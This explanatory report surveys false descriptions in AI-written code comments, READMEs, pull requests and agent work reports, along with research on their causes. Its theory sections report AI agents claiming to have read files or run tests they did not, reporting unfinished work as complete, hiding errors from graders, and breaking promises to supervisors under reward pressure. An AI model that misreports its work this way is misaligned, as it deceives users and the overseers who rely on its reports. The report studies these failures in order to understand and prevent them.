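# False and Incoherent Descriptions of AI-Generated Software

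## Descriptions of software and the ways they can be false

Large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, write both program code and the prose that accompanies it, such as comments in the code, installation instructions, and the message that the work is finished. A description is any text that states what a program does, from a one-line comment to a product page in a shop. It is false when the program's behaviour contradicts at least one of its claims.

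### The texts and their readers

The smallest description is the comment, a line or paragraph in the source code that the computer ignores and other programmers read. A programmer who has to change a function often starts from its comment instead of working through the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier study of people checking AI-generated code, in which one participant relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code lacked.

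A README is the file that introduces a software project. Users depend on it to install the software, set up logins and choose among third-party tools, according to *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Most of them never open the code. A specification is a statement of what a program should do, in prose or in logic. Programmers build from it, and testers later check the program against it.

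To change a shared software project, a contributor submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a written description for others to review. Increasingly, the contributor is a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and reports on the result with little supervision. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that reviewers rely more on the description when an agent wrote the changes, because they cannot see how the agent arrived at them.

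The agent also writes a work report, which tells the user what it did and what now works. Yang and colleagues point out that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions. Many hand over a task and come back to the report. A second agent that continues the job in a new session may rely on the same report, so a false sentence in it can become a premise for further work even if no person has read it.

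The last kind of description is the text on a product page or printed box. It is written for buyers, who are the least able of all these readers to check it. A programmer can compare a comment with the code below it, and a reviewer can look at the list of changed lines, but a buyer usually pays before running the program.

### Tests, oracles and transcripts

A test runs a program on an input and checks whether the result is correct. The test oracle is whatever decides if it is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the difficulty of deciding this with a function that should return true for leap years. The function returns false for 1900, which is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. To judge the result, the tester needs a source for that rule.

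Mughal and Bilal classify test oracles by the source of their authority, which may be a written specification, a person's judgement, a separate program that does the same job, only what a language model learned in training, or the code under test. A tester who treats the program's current output as correct will notice if a later change alters it, but will not notice a fault that was there from the start. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that tests written by models are prone to this weakness, recording observed behaviour instead of intended behaviour. "All tests pass" can therefore be true of a program that does the wrong thing.

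Agents also leave a transcript, which records their messages, their tool calls (the commands they run and the files they open) and the results that came back, in sequence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked" even if the airline's database holds no reservation.

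A claim can be unsupported without being false. Suppose an agent edits the login code, never runs it, and reports that login now works. The report may well be true, but it is unsupported because the available evidence does not establish it. Yang and colleagues separate unsupported claims from those that the evidence contradicts. A study that counts both as errors will report more errors than one that counts only contradictions.

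### When text and program disagree

The same sentence can state a requirement for a program before it is written and describe the program afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks call centres. Its specification requires a blacklist of numbers that the app updates every so many days, say seven. Before anyone has written the app, "the list updates every seven days" is a demand, but once the app exists, a user will read the same sentence as a description of what the app does.

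The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, bases the difference on what he calls the direction of governance. If a system disagrees with its specification, the developers should repair the system, but if it disagrees with a model of it (a description, in the terms used here), they should correct the model. Turner concedes that this is an idealisation. Developers do revise specifications, for instance when the cost turns out too high or when the specification never captured what the client wanted.

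Now suppose the app updates its list every thirty days. The mismatch is plain, but it does not tell anyone which side to fix. Perhaps the programmer made a slip. Perhaps the client agreed to thirty days to save on data charges and nobody edited the text. *CCISolver* (2025), a work on comments that no longer fit their code, puts the mismatch into a formula:

f(M′) ≠ g(C)

Here M′ is a function after a programmer has changed it, f(M′) is what it now does, C is the old comment, and g(C) is what the comment means. The inequality holds whether the code or the comment is wrong. The repair task in the same work keeps the code fixed and looks for a new comment C′ such that f(M′) = g(C′). This is sensible if the programmer intended the change, but if the change introduced a fault, rewriting the comment makes it match the faulty code and removes what may be the only record of what the function was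 for.

When a description and a program disagree, deciding which is at fault takes evidence from outside both. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a case from the Linux kernel in which developers had renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide still gave the old name. The recorded code change left little doubt that the guide was at fault, and the maintainers accepted a correction to it. This report calls a description false if someone who believes it will be wrong about the program, whether the fault lies in the description or the code.

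Most research on "hallucination" in programming evaluates the code, usually against the request, rather than descriptions of the code. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, apply the word to code that is illogical, incorrect or unfaithful to the requirements. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reserve it for output that looks plausible but rests on something fabricated or unsupported by the context, such as a call to a library function that does not exist. They acknowledge that this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Hallucination rates from this research are a poor guide to how often descriptions are false, since a faulty program can have an accurate README that lists its faults.

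### Five kinds of error

The examples in this table are constructed.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Phantom feature: the program lacks a feature that the text presents as existing | "Export your notes as a PDF", in an app with no export function |
| Wrong detail: the feature exists but works differently | "Saves your work every 30 seconds", when it saves every five minutes |
| Claim too broad: the text is true only in some cases | "Opens any image file", when it opens two formats |
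| Stale text: the text was true before the code changed | "Start the program with run.sh", after the developers renamed that file |
| Incoherent requirements: no program can meet them all | "Every function works without a network" and "the score table always shows other players' latest results" |

The kinds overlap because "stale" describes a text's history, while the first three labels describe its content. For example, a README that still lists an export button the developers removed last month is stale and contains a phantom feature.

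Text can also go out of date when neither it nor the command it recommends has changed. Gao, Lin and colleagues describe the case of youtube-dl, a tool for downloading online videos. In February 2023 a change at YouTube broke it. The developers corrected the code the next day but published no new stable release. The README still listed `youtube-dl -U` as the way to update, but that command kept fetching a version from December 2021 and displayed a message that users were up to date. Over the following three and a half months, people opened 670 issues (public fault reports) on the project, and 518 of them concerned the failure that the developers had already fixed. It is unknown how many of the people who reported the failure had first followed the README, though a correct instruction would have given them a way to get the fix.

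Unlike the other faults, incoherence in the requirements exists before any program does, and changing the code cannot remove it. If no program can satisfy all the requirements together, at least one of them will be false when the specification is later used to describe whatever the developers built. Contradiction has a stricter definition for specifications in formal logic, where a computer can sometimes detect it.

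### What a description may leave out

Every description of software leaves out nearly all of the details. Omitting how a program sorts its menus from a README is harmless, and including it would make the README worse. An omission becomes harmful when a reader would reasonably conclude something false from the text and act on it.

Lists often mislead by omission. The documentation of Spring Boot, a widely used framework for Java programs, listed the common login providers for which the framework had ready-made settings, but it left out X, which was also supported. Baek and colleagues count this as an error, and the maintainers accepted the correction. Every entry in the list was true, but people tend to read such a list as complete, so a developer who wanted logins through X could have written settings that already existed.

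Omissions can do more harm in pull requests. Gong and colleagues have a category for descriptions that leave out significant changes. For example, a hypothetical request titled "Fix spelling in the menu" might also change how the program stores passwords. The title is accurate, but a reviewer who trusts it could miss the password change. Significance is a matter of judgement, so two careful annotators can disagree about it, though they would not disagree about whether an export button is missing.

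### A constructed example

In this constructed example, an AI model has written a small single-player game that runs in a web browser. Real cases are messier. At the end, the game shows a table of high scores that lists the player's result with a dozen others, which appear under names the model invented when it wrote the code. The game stores the table on the player's device. The README contains the sentence "Compete with players worldwide in real time."

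That sentence is short and makes at least four claims.

| Claim | What would make it true | What the game does |
|---|---|---|
| There are other players | At least two people can take part | One person plays; the other names are invented |
| The player competes with them | Real people's results enter one ranking | The ranking works, but the rivals are fixed entries |
| They are spread across the world | Scores or moves travel between devices | Everything stays on one device |
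| The contest is in real time | Other people's results arrive during play | Nothing arrives |

Splitting the sentence gives a tester something definite to look for in each row. It also shows that the number of errors depends on what is counted. All four claims are false because the software has no connection between players, so the README has either four false claims or one phantom feature. A study that counts descriptions with at least one error would record one case.

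"Real time" is also vague. It could mean live matches or only a shared table that refreshes every few seconds. The game has neither, so the description is false either way.

Someone who plays the game once will probably believe the README, because the game shows a table of names and a good round moves the player up. The display matches the README because the same model produced both. A player would need something like a second device to discover that the devices don't share scores.

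If the developer asked for a solo game, the sentence should be removed from the README. If the developer asked for an online game, the sentence describes a requirement that the program has not met, and removing it would hide the missing work.

### Two cases without AI

People made these errors on packaging and shop pages well before models wrote either. Sony's *ASTRO BOT Rescue Mission*, a platform game for the PlayStation VR headset, came out on 2 October 2018, according to its PlayStation Store page. The back of the box listed "1-4 Players". Road to VR's *No Plans for 'Astro Bot' Co-op Multiplayer, Sony Confirms* reported that the fine print read "Robust internet connection required to download software patch to enable local co-op functionality." Sony apologised for a misprint and said it had no plans to add multiplayer features.

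This is a clear example of a phantom feature, and the fine print made the false claim more believable. A bare "1-4" would have looked like a slip, but the note about the patch and the connection it needed seemed to come from someone who knew the plan. The note also fitted what fans already knew, since the game grew out of a mini-game that did have local co-operative play.

*Party Animals*, a brawling game by the Chinese studio Recreate Games, is a harder case. Its Steam store page invited players to "Paw it out with your friends both online and offline." GameRevolution's *Party Animals Offline Mode* reports that on 20 September 2023 the studio removed the reference to offline play, and angry buyers filled the page with negative reviews. The studio replied that by "offline" it had meant friends sharing one device and screen, and that English was not its first language. Friends could share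 a screen, but only while connected to the game's servers, so a group without internet could not play at all.

The sentence was true, if clumsy, as the studio meant it, but false as most English-speaking buyers would read it. A press release carried by Games Press had also advertised "online or offline modes". The word "modes" is hard to reconcile with the studio's explanation, though a second translation error could account for it. The studio later used wording, quoted by Superpixel, that invites friends to "huddle together for chaotic fun on the same screen". This describes what the game can do but doesn't mention network play, so it still gives the group on the sofa no warning.

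## Theories of why a model writes a plausible but false description

A language model might describe a solo game with the line "Compete with players worldwide in real time" for several reasons. It may be describing what games of that kind usually offer, or a server that it planned and never built. It may not have read the file that would have shown the claim was false. Its training may also have favoured confident claims whether or not they were true. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same sentence, but they predict different patterns of error, so researchers can test them separately.

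### Inference from names and genre

Language models learn from text in which code appears alongside descriptions of it. Most functions called `sort_by_date` do sort by date, and most are described that way in their comments. A model can therefore write an acceptable comment based largely on the function's name, giving little weight to its body. The comment will be wrong if the body does something else, for instance because a programmer changed it to sort by size and kept the old name. Models may rely on genre in the same way. Games with a score table are often advertised as having online opponents, so a model that recognises the genre may mention online opponents when describing a game that has none.

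If this account is right, errors should tend to match what the name suggests, and changing the name without changing the behaviour should change the description. The account would be doubtful if descriptions stayed the same after renaming, or if misleading names caused no more errors than meaningless ones.

The evidence mostly supports the theory that names can mislead a model about what code does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that misleading names could steer models' output, including code summaries, toward what the names suggested. The effect of changing a single name varied with its role. Frequency could not explain this variation, since function names appeared least often, 1.11 times on average. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which misleading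 or shuffled names hurt code analysis more than random strings did. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obfuscated code but kept names that were wrong but plausible, which the next reader of the cleaned-up program would see as descriptions of the code.

Names in code also help models recognise what it does. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) replaced names with random ones and asked models to recognise algorithms. The models found fewer of the real instances (recall fell by four to five percentage points), but a larger share of what they identified was correct. One possible reason is that they could no longer mistake a method for a sorting algorithm just because it was called "sort".

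How much a model can recover from the body alone depends on the program and the task. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT could explain puzzle programs but gave no useful review after the researchers renamed everything and inserted dummy code. That test changed two things at once, on a model that is now very old. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that, without names, summaries of one set of programs became line-by-line narration, while two puzzle programs still got correct summaries. In another example, removing the names made no difference when the model had to work out a program's output. Perhaps a puzzle program's steps show its purpose, whereas a billing program's steps don't show what the business wanted it for.

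All of these experiments changed names but not the genre. Their results plausibly extend from a misnamed function to a whole game with imaginary rivals, but this is an inference.

### Missing context

A model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which consists of the request, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. On a large project, a coding agent opens only some of the files. Suppose it has read the file that draws a game's score table but not the one that fills it. The drawing code handles a dozen names and ranks, but only the unread file shows whether the names belong to real people. To describe the table, the agent may well rely on what such games usually do. The description would then result from both missing context and inference from genre.

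If a model writes false descriptions because it hasn't seen the relevant code, its false claims should concern behaviour in files it never opened, and they should disappear when someone supplies those files. This is fairly easy to check against the transcript, and a false claim about something already in the agent's context counts against the theory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in its OverclaimBench test claimed to have read files they had never opened, although the record of what they had opened was already in their context and all the files would have fitted there.

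A model can also fail to use information it has been given. In an example from *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the task defines the value at position 1 of a number sequence as 3, but the generated code sets it to 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues distinguish failures to retain or recall the context from errors in reasoning about it, but warn that it is often impossible to tell from the output alone which happened. They study code, but the same difficulty arises with a false comment.

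Missing context cannot explain why the model makes a claim when it could admit that it hasn't seen the file. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed every image from a set of questions about images. OpenAI classed 87% of the responses from its earlier reasoning model, o3, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking. Both models lacked the same images, so missing context cannot account for the difference. OpenAI had trained the newer model to admit when it could not do a task.

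### A plan that the agent never revised

An agent might start building a game with a plan that includes an "online score table with live updates", then find that it has no server to connect to and store the scores on the player's device instead. The plan is still in its context, written in full, unhedged sentences, while the change appears only in a few lines of code. When the agent writes the README, the plan is the closest thing it has to a finished description, so it lists the online score table as a feature. An agent that wrote the README first and never updated it would leave the same false claim in place.

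On this account, the agent has read the relevant code, because it wrote it, but its description follows its plan. False claims should then echo the plan, often in similar words, and cluster where the work departed from it. One could test this by giving a second model the finished code without the plan and asking it for a README. If the second model made the same false claims, the plan would not be needed to explain them. Many false claims that matched nothing in the plan or the original request would also count against the account.

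There is less evidence for the theory that a model describes the software it planned rather than the software it built. Smyth and colleagues mention SPADE-Bench, a 2026 test by Bu and colleagues that uses simulated tools and deliberate pressure to score how far an agent's tool calls diverge from its declared plan. But an agent that departs from its plan might still describe the result accurately. The theory also requires evidence that the description matches the plan when the software doesn't, and recorded coding sessions are the natural place to look for that.

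### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation of how false statements arise and why they persist.

The first part concerns a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text and has had no further training. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues connect writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that, roughly,

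rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts two terms that are usually small. Consistent with this, *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about rarer concepts, and found similar behaviour for concepts that do not exist.

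No training text mentions a newly written program, so it is even rarer in the training data than a birthday. But unlike a birthday, the program's behaviour can be worked out from its code, so the bound does not directly apply.

The second part is about scoring. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

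p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is above zero, that is, when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a correct answer scores 1 and wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score from guessing equals the probability of being right. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and admitting ignorance scores 0, so it should guess. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The model should then guess only if its chance of being right is above one half, so here it should abstain.

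Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), or 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They looked at ten benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which accepts a software fix if it passes the unit tests.

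OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much such scoring can hide. Web access was turned off. The last two columns apply the formula to the published rates, which are treated as shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

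The usual scoring rates o4-mini slightly higher, though it was wrong nearly three times as often. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. On questions about people, o3 made more claims than its predecessor o1, for reasons OpenAI did not know, and so gave both more right answers (0.59 against 0.47) and more fabricated ones (0.33 against 0.16).

The argument fits exam questions better than README files. An exam question requires an answer, but an author who isn't sure that an app works on phones can leave phones out of the README. There is still pressure to guess if the grader prefers fuller descriptions, or if a habit of guessing learned on exams carries over. SWE-bench puts no direct pressure on the prose, because its unit tests don't check whether the description is accurate.

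If models write false descriptions because they are guessing, false claims should be most common where the model is least sure, and they should become rarer when errors are penalized. This explanation would be much weaker if a model kept making false claims after training with a real penalty. It also has trouble accounting for claims that have no chance of being true. For example, when an agent reports running a test it never ran, its own record shows that the claim is almost certainly false. Such a claim earns no reward, even when errors carry no penalty, unless the grader fails to notice that it is false.

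### Training that rewards apparent success

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Graders can be people, test programs or other models. If the grader cannot check whether the work is complete, a false report of success may score as well as a true one and better than an honest report of failure. Over many tasks, training then makes false reports more common.

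*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple version mathematically. An agent installs two pieces of software, and an evaluator reads only the log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent has added a command that suppresses it. When the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers this log to one that shows an error, and training on that preference teaches the agent to suppress errors.

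Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the visible part. The overestimate is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Lang and colleagues call behaviour "deceptive inflation" if, compared with a reference, it raises both the evaluator's average overestimate and the evaluator's score. They then consider an agent whose behaviour is the best possible according to the evaluator but not in reality. If a given state of the computer always looks the same to the evaluator, such an agent must either inflate in this sense or sacrifice real value to make its work look better.

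The theory also predicts that the evaluator's suspicion changes what the agent learns. In a simulation of the installation example, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. In a companion example, too much suspicion caused a different problem. The evaluator doubted that a silent installation had happened, which taught the agent to produce long logs that nobody wanted.

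The theorem does not cover work reports, because Lang and colleagues exclude cases where the agent itself tells the evaluator what happened. But the reasoning seems to apply to work reports too, since writing a false sentence is even easier than suppressing an error.

OpenAI's 2025 account of o3 fits this mechanism. OpenAI said the model sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or invented past experiences. It attributed this to reinforcement learning, in which models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. For the next model, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI built tasks with obstacles the model could not overcome, such as missing network access, and rewarded it for admitting failure. On coding tasks of this kind, o3 gave deceptive responses 47% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 17%. The explanation predicts this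 drop, but the comparison is not a clean test because the two models differ in many other ways.

In the same year, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it described actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop outside the chat. One of several causes Transluce suggested was missing context. The system discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, so the model could not refer to it when a user later asked how it had reached an answer.

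*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tests more directly whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader at the expense of its developers. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary observation cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained one copy of each on invented memos, articles and similar documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the preferences swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain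 editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs made a difference that grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run, which supports the account. A second test, in which the model was tempted to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In separate tests on neutral questions of coding style, the model also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while its responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. That makes it unlikely that late versions had simply absorbed the documents better. However, the results come from a single training run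 and mostly short tasks, and breaking a promise differs from writing a false README.

### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization

If training is part of the cause, it could have gone wrong in the scores or in what the model learned from them. In specification gaming, the grader gives high scores to false reports of success, and the model learns to write them. In goal misgeneralization, the scores are correct, but the model learns a different rule that also fits them. For example, every training task may have been feasible, so that every high-scoring report of success was true. The rules "finish by reporting success" and "report what happened" would then score equally well, and would lead to different reports only when the model met a task it could not finish. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known video game example, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run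 to the right instead.

Training records could show whether a model writes false reports because it learned to game its graders or because it misgeneralized. It is gaming if false reports earned high scores in training, and misgeneralization if they lost points or never occurred. OpenAI's mention of fallible graders suggests gaming, but its account of o3 does not include the scores that false reports received.

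The success of its remedy is also consistent with both explanations. Rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks corrects the scores if the scores were bad, and adds the missing cases if the training tasks were too easy. The experiment with swapped beliefs fits both explanations too. A model may have learned to follow its grader because the grader rewarded things the developers did not want, or because following the grader coincided with doing what they wanted.

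The right way to prevent false descriptions depends on which theory is correct. Developers need graders that check the work behind the report to prevent gaming, and more varied training tasks to prevent misgeneralization. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied tasks may not help with a model that does what it predicts its grader will reward. Such a model will score as well as an honest one if it predicts the grader correctly on the new tasks.

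### Whether the model could have known

Misleading names, unread files, old plans and guessing can produce false descriptions without any intent to mislead, although a guess stated without a hedge overstates the model's confidence. Rewarding a model for apparent success can also produce them without intent, since deceptive inflation is defined by the evaluator's overestimate and the agent's score, not by what the agent knows. Intent becomes a serious question only when the model had the means to know that its statement was false.

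Transcripts are good evidence of whether a model had information that contradicted its description. If an agent reports that all tests pass but its commands include no test run, the contradicting information was in its context. The model may still not have used that information, since models also fail to use facts in their own instructions.

The reasoning that some models write before answering can help show why a description is false. Halstead and Westover, in a post on OpenAI's o3-mini, describe requests to carry out a program's steps exactly as written and report the result. When a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have done this, the cause could be hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. They found that o3-mini's reasoning on certain difficult requests often revealed intentional deception. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the reasoning behind a much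 larger sample of ordinary conversations, most of which may not have involved software. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate validation set, about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong and it missed about a sixth of the real cases.

Reasoning that shows no intent to deceive is weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't correspond closely to the final action. They also cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without knowing that a particular sentence is false.

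## Experiments on generated comments and code summaries

Researchers can directly measure how often models describe code falsely by asking them to describe code and having people check the descriptions. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) did this in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, using 180 Java methods (functions) from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. They removed the existing comments and asked StarCoder, a model anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write new ones.

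This gave 540 comments. The first author compared each one with the original human comment, the method's code and the code of any methods it called, and labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained any false statement. The second author independently labelled a subset. The two then discussed the subset and agreed on labels, which the first author's labels matched in 87% of cases.

At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. All three models described the same methods, so easier code does not explain the difference. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites one of the earliest evaluations of this kind, in which 67.2% of the explanations by OpenAI's Codex were correct, which is close to the result for GPT-3.5.

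### Four kinds of mistake

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's inaccurate comments into four types.

Some generated comments misstated what the code was meant to do. One method sets how a program compresses the contents of an archive, and its original comment lists four supported options. GPT-3.5 wrote that any option in the program's longer list would work. Neither the method nor its class showed the model this restriction. Kang and colleagues consider such errors hard to check without asking a developer, although trying an option outside those four might well have exposed the mistake here.

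Other comments referred to code that does not exist. GPT-3.5 described a method called `getOptions` as returning everything added with the `addOption` method, but the relevant classes have no `addOption`. Programs often pair a "get" method with an "add" method, so GPT-3.5 seems to have inferred `addOption` from the name `getOptions`.

A third group of errors concerned code outside the prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote that the object returned by one method includes start and end locations in the source code, but the object's class, which was not in the prompt, has no fields for them.

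In the last type, the model misdescribed code it had been given. One method returns NaN ("not a number", a value for undefined results) if a certain parameter is zero or negative. GPT-3.5 wrote that the method throws an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. A programmer who believed this would write code to catch an exception that is never thrown, and the NaN could spread unnoticed through later calculations.

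The last two types were more common than the first two. They call for different remedies, because showing the model more files might have prevented the mistake about locations but not the one about NaN. Running the program can often reveal both, so Kang and colleagues proposed document testing.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) classifies coding agents' claims differently, by how they are wrong. A claim may refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, misstate what the right thing does, leave out cases, or extend something true only under certain conditions too broadly. The compression comment would probably count as too broad, and the NaN comment as a misstatement. An annotator can apply these labels without a theory of what information the model had.

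### From one comment to a whole file

A rate of one in five may sound tolerable for a single comment, but programmers read whole files. If a share q of comments contain an error and the errors are independent, a file of n comments is free of error with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.2 and n = 10, this is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so about 11% of such files would be free of errors. At GPT-3.5's error rate of one third, under 2% of files would be free of errors. For 90% of files to have no errors, the error rate per comment would have to fall to about 1%.

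Errors are probably not independent. A model's mistake about a class may recur in every comment that mentions the class. More files would then have no false comments, but the rest would have more of them, and the average would still be two in ten. In the extreme case, every comment would be false in one file out of five, and the other four files would have no errors.

### Descriptions of code changes

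Models also write commit messages, the short notes that programmers save with their changes to code, and review comments, which point out problems in someone else's change. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, trained three models on each task and gave them the changed lines and a little surrounding code. The models were CCT5, a small model specialised in code changes, and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with seven to eight billion parameters. The sample was 268 changes for commit messages and 264 for review comments, or 1,596 outputs across the three models.

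Two annotators used a flowchart to label the texts. They accepted a text if it meant the same as the human-written one. Otherwise, they labelled it a hallucination if it clearly departed from the code change, the task or its own logic, and "unsure" if they needed more facts about the project to decide. The table gives percentages of all outputs.

| Task and model | All hallucinations | Of these, in conflict with the code change | Unsure |
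|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, CCT5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 5.6 |
| Commit messages, Llama 3.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Commit messages, Qwen2.5 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Review comments, CCT5 | 47.0 | 26.5 | 22.0 |
| Review comments, Llama 3.1 | 46.2 | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| Review comments, Qwen2.5 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 43.2 |

The middle column comes closest to false description. In one case the code applied to protocol versions below 3, but the model's commit message described a fix for version 3. In many of the other hallucinated review comments, the model failed to do the task. "This is a temporary fix", for example, describes a change without reviewing it, and could be true. The headline figure of nearly half for review comments therefore overstates how many described the code falsely.

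The cases marked "unsure" could change the ranking of the models. Qwen2.5 had the fewest known hallucinations in commit messages, but if every unsure case were also a hallucination, its rate would be 29.5%, compared with 25.1% for CCT5.

The annotators had difficulty agreeing even on the cases they eventually settled. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the first trial round, it was 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages. It rose to only 0.56 and 0.38 after the annotators revised their guidelines, and came close to 1 only after they discussed their disagreements.

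### Quality ratings and error rates

Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, seem to report much more favourable results. They chose 142 classes and 273 methods from three popular Java projects, all in files newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the comments. Two of them then rated GPT-3.5's comments against the originals on a four-point scale, with a kappa of 0.54 before they discussed their ratings and agreed on final scores. They rated 58.8% of the comments at least equivalent to the originals, including 27.7% they considered better. Another 21.4% needed minor changes, 17.1% needed major ones, and only 2.7% were entirely incorrect.

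This was the same version of GPT-3.5 that Kang and colleagues had used, and they had found false statements in about a third of its comments. The two results are compatible because a comment with one false sentence among five true ones is inaccurate by Kang's rule but far from "entirely incorrect". The middle ratings also include comments that are true but incomplete. One comment lost a point for saying only that a method reverses an array, when the original also mentioned an equivalent, slower method. Based on these ratings, the share of comments with a false statement could be anywhere from a few per cent to 40% or more.

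Another problem is that the top rating rewarded extra information. Each extra sentence could add a false claim, and the raters looked at the code only when they felt they needed to.

Guelman and colleagues also give a rare indication of how accurate human-written comments are. Before the experiment, they read the original comments and replaced the 6% that either author thought inaccurate. The comments came from well-maintained projects, so the rate may be higher elsewhere. This suggests that a fair target error rate for models is above zero.

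A larger study falls between these two in strictness. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted one comment from each of 500 files per language and had five open models fill the gap, given the first three tokens (words or parts of words) of the original. Speakers of each language with programming experience labelled all 12,500 results. A "correct" comment had to contain all the information in the original, and a spelling mistake could make a comment only partly correct. In English, they judged 64% correct, 28% partly correct and 8% incorrect. In Chinese, they judged only 12% correct.

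The annotators recorded 406 hallucinations in the English comments, and Katzy and colleagues call 352 of these educated guesses from the surrounding code. This fits the view that models fill gaps with plausible content, though it does not show which cues the models used.

### Omission and invention in bug reports

A bug report describes a software fault, so a summary of the report describes the software indirectly. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 to summarise 80 reports from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, under three headings: how to reproduce the fault, what happens, and what should happen. They instructed the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked the information.

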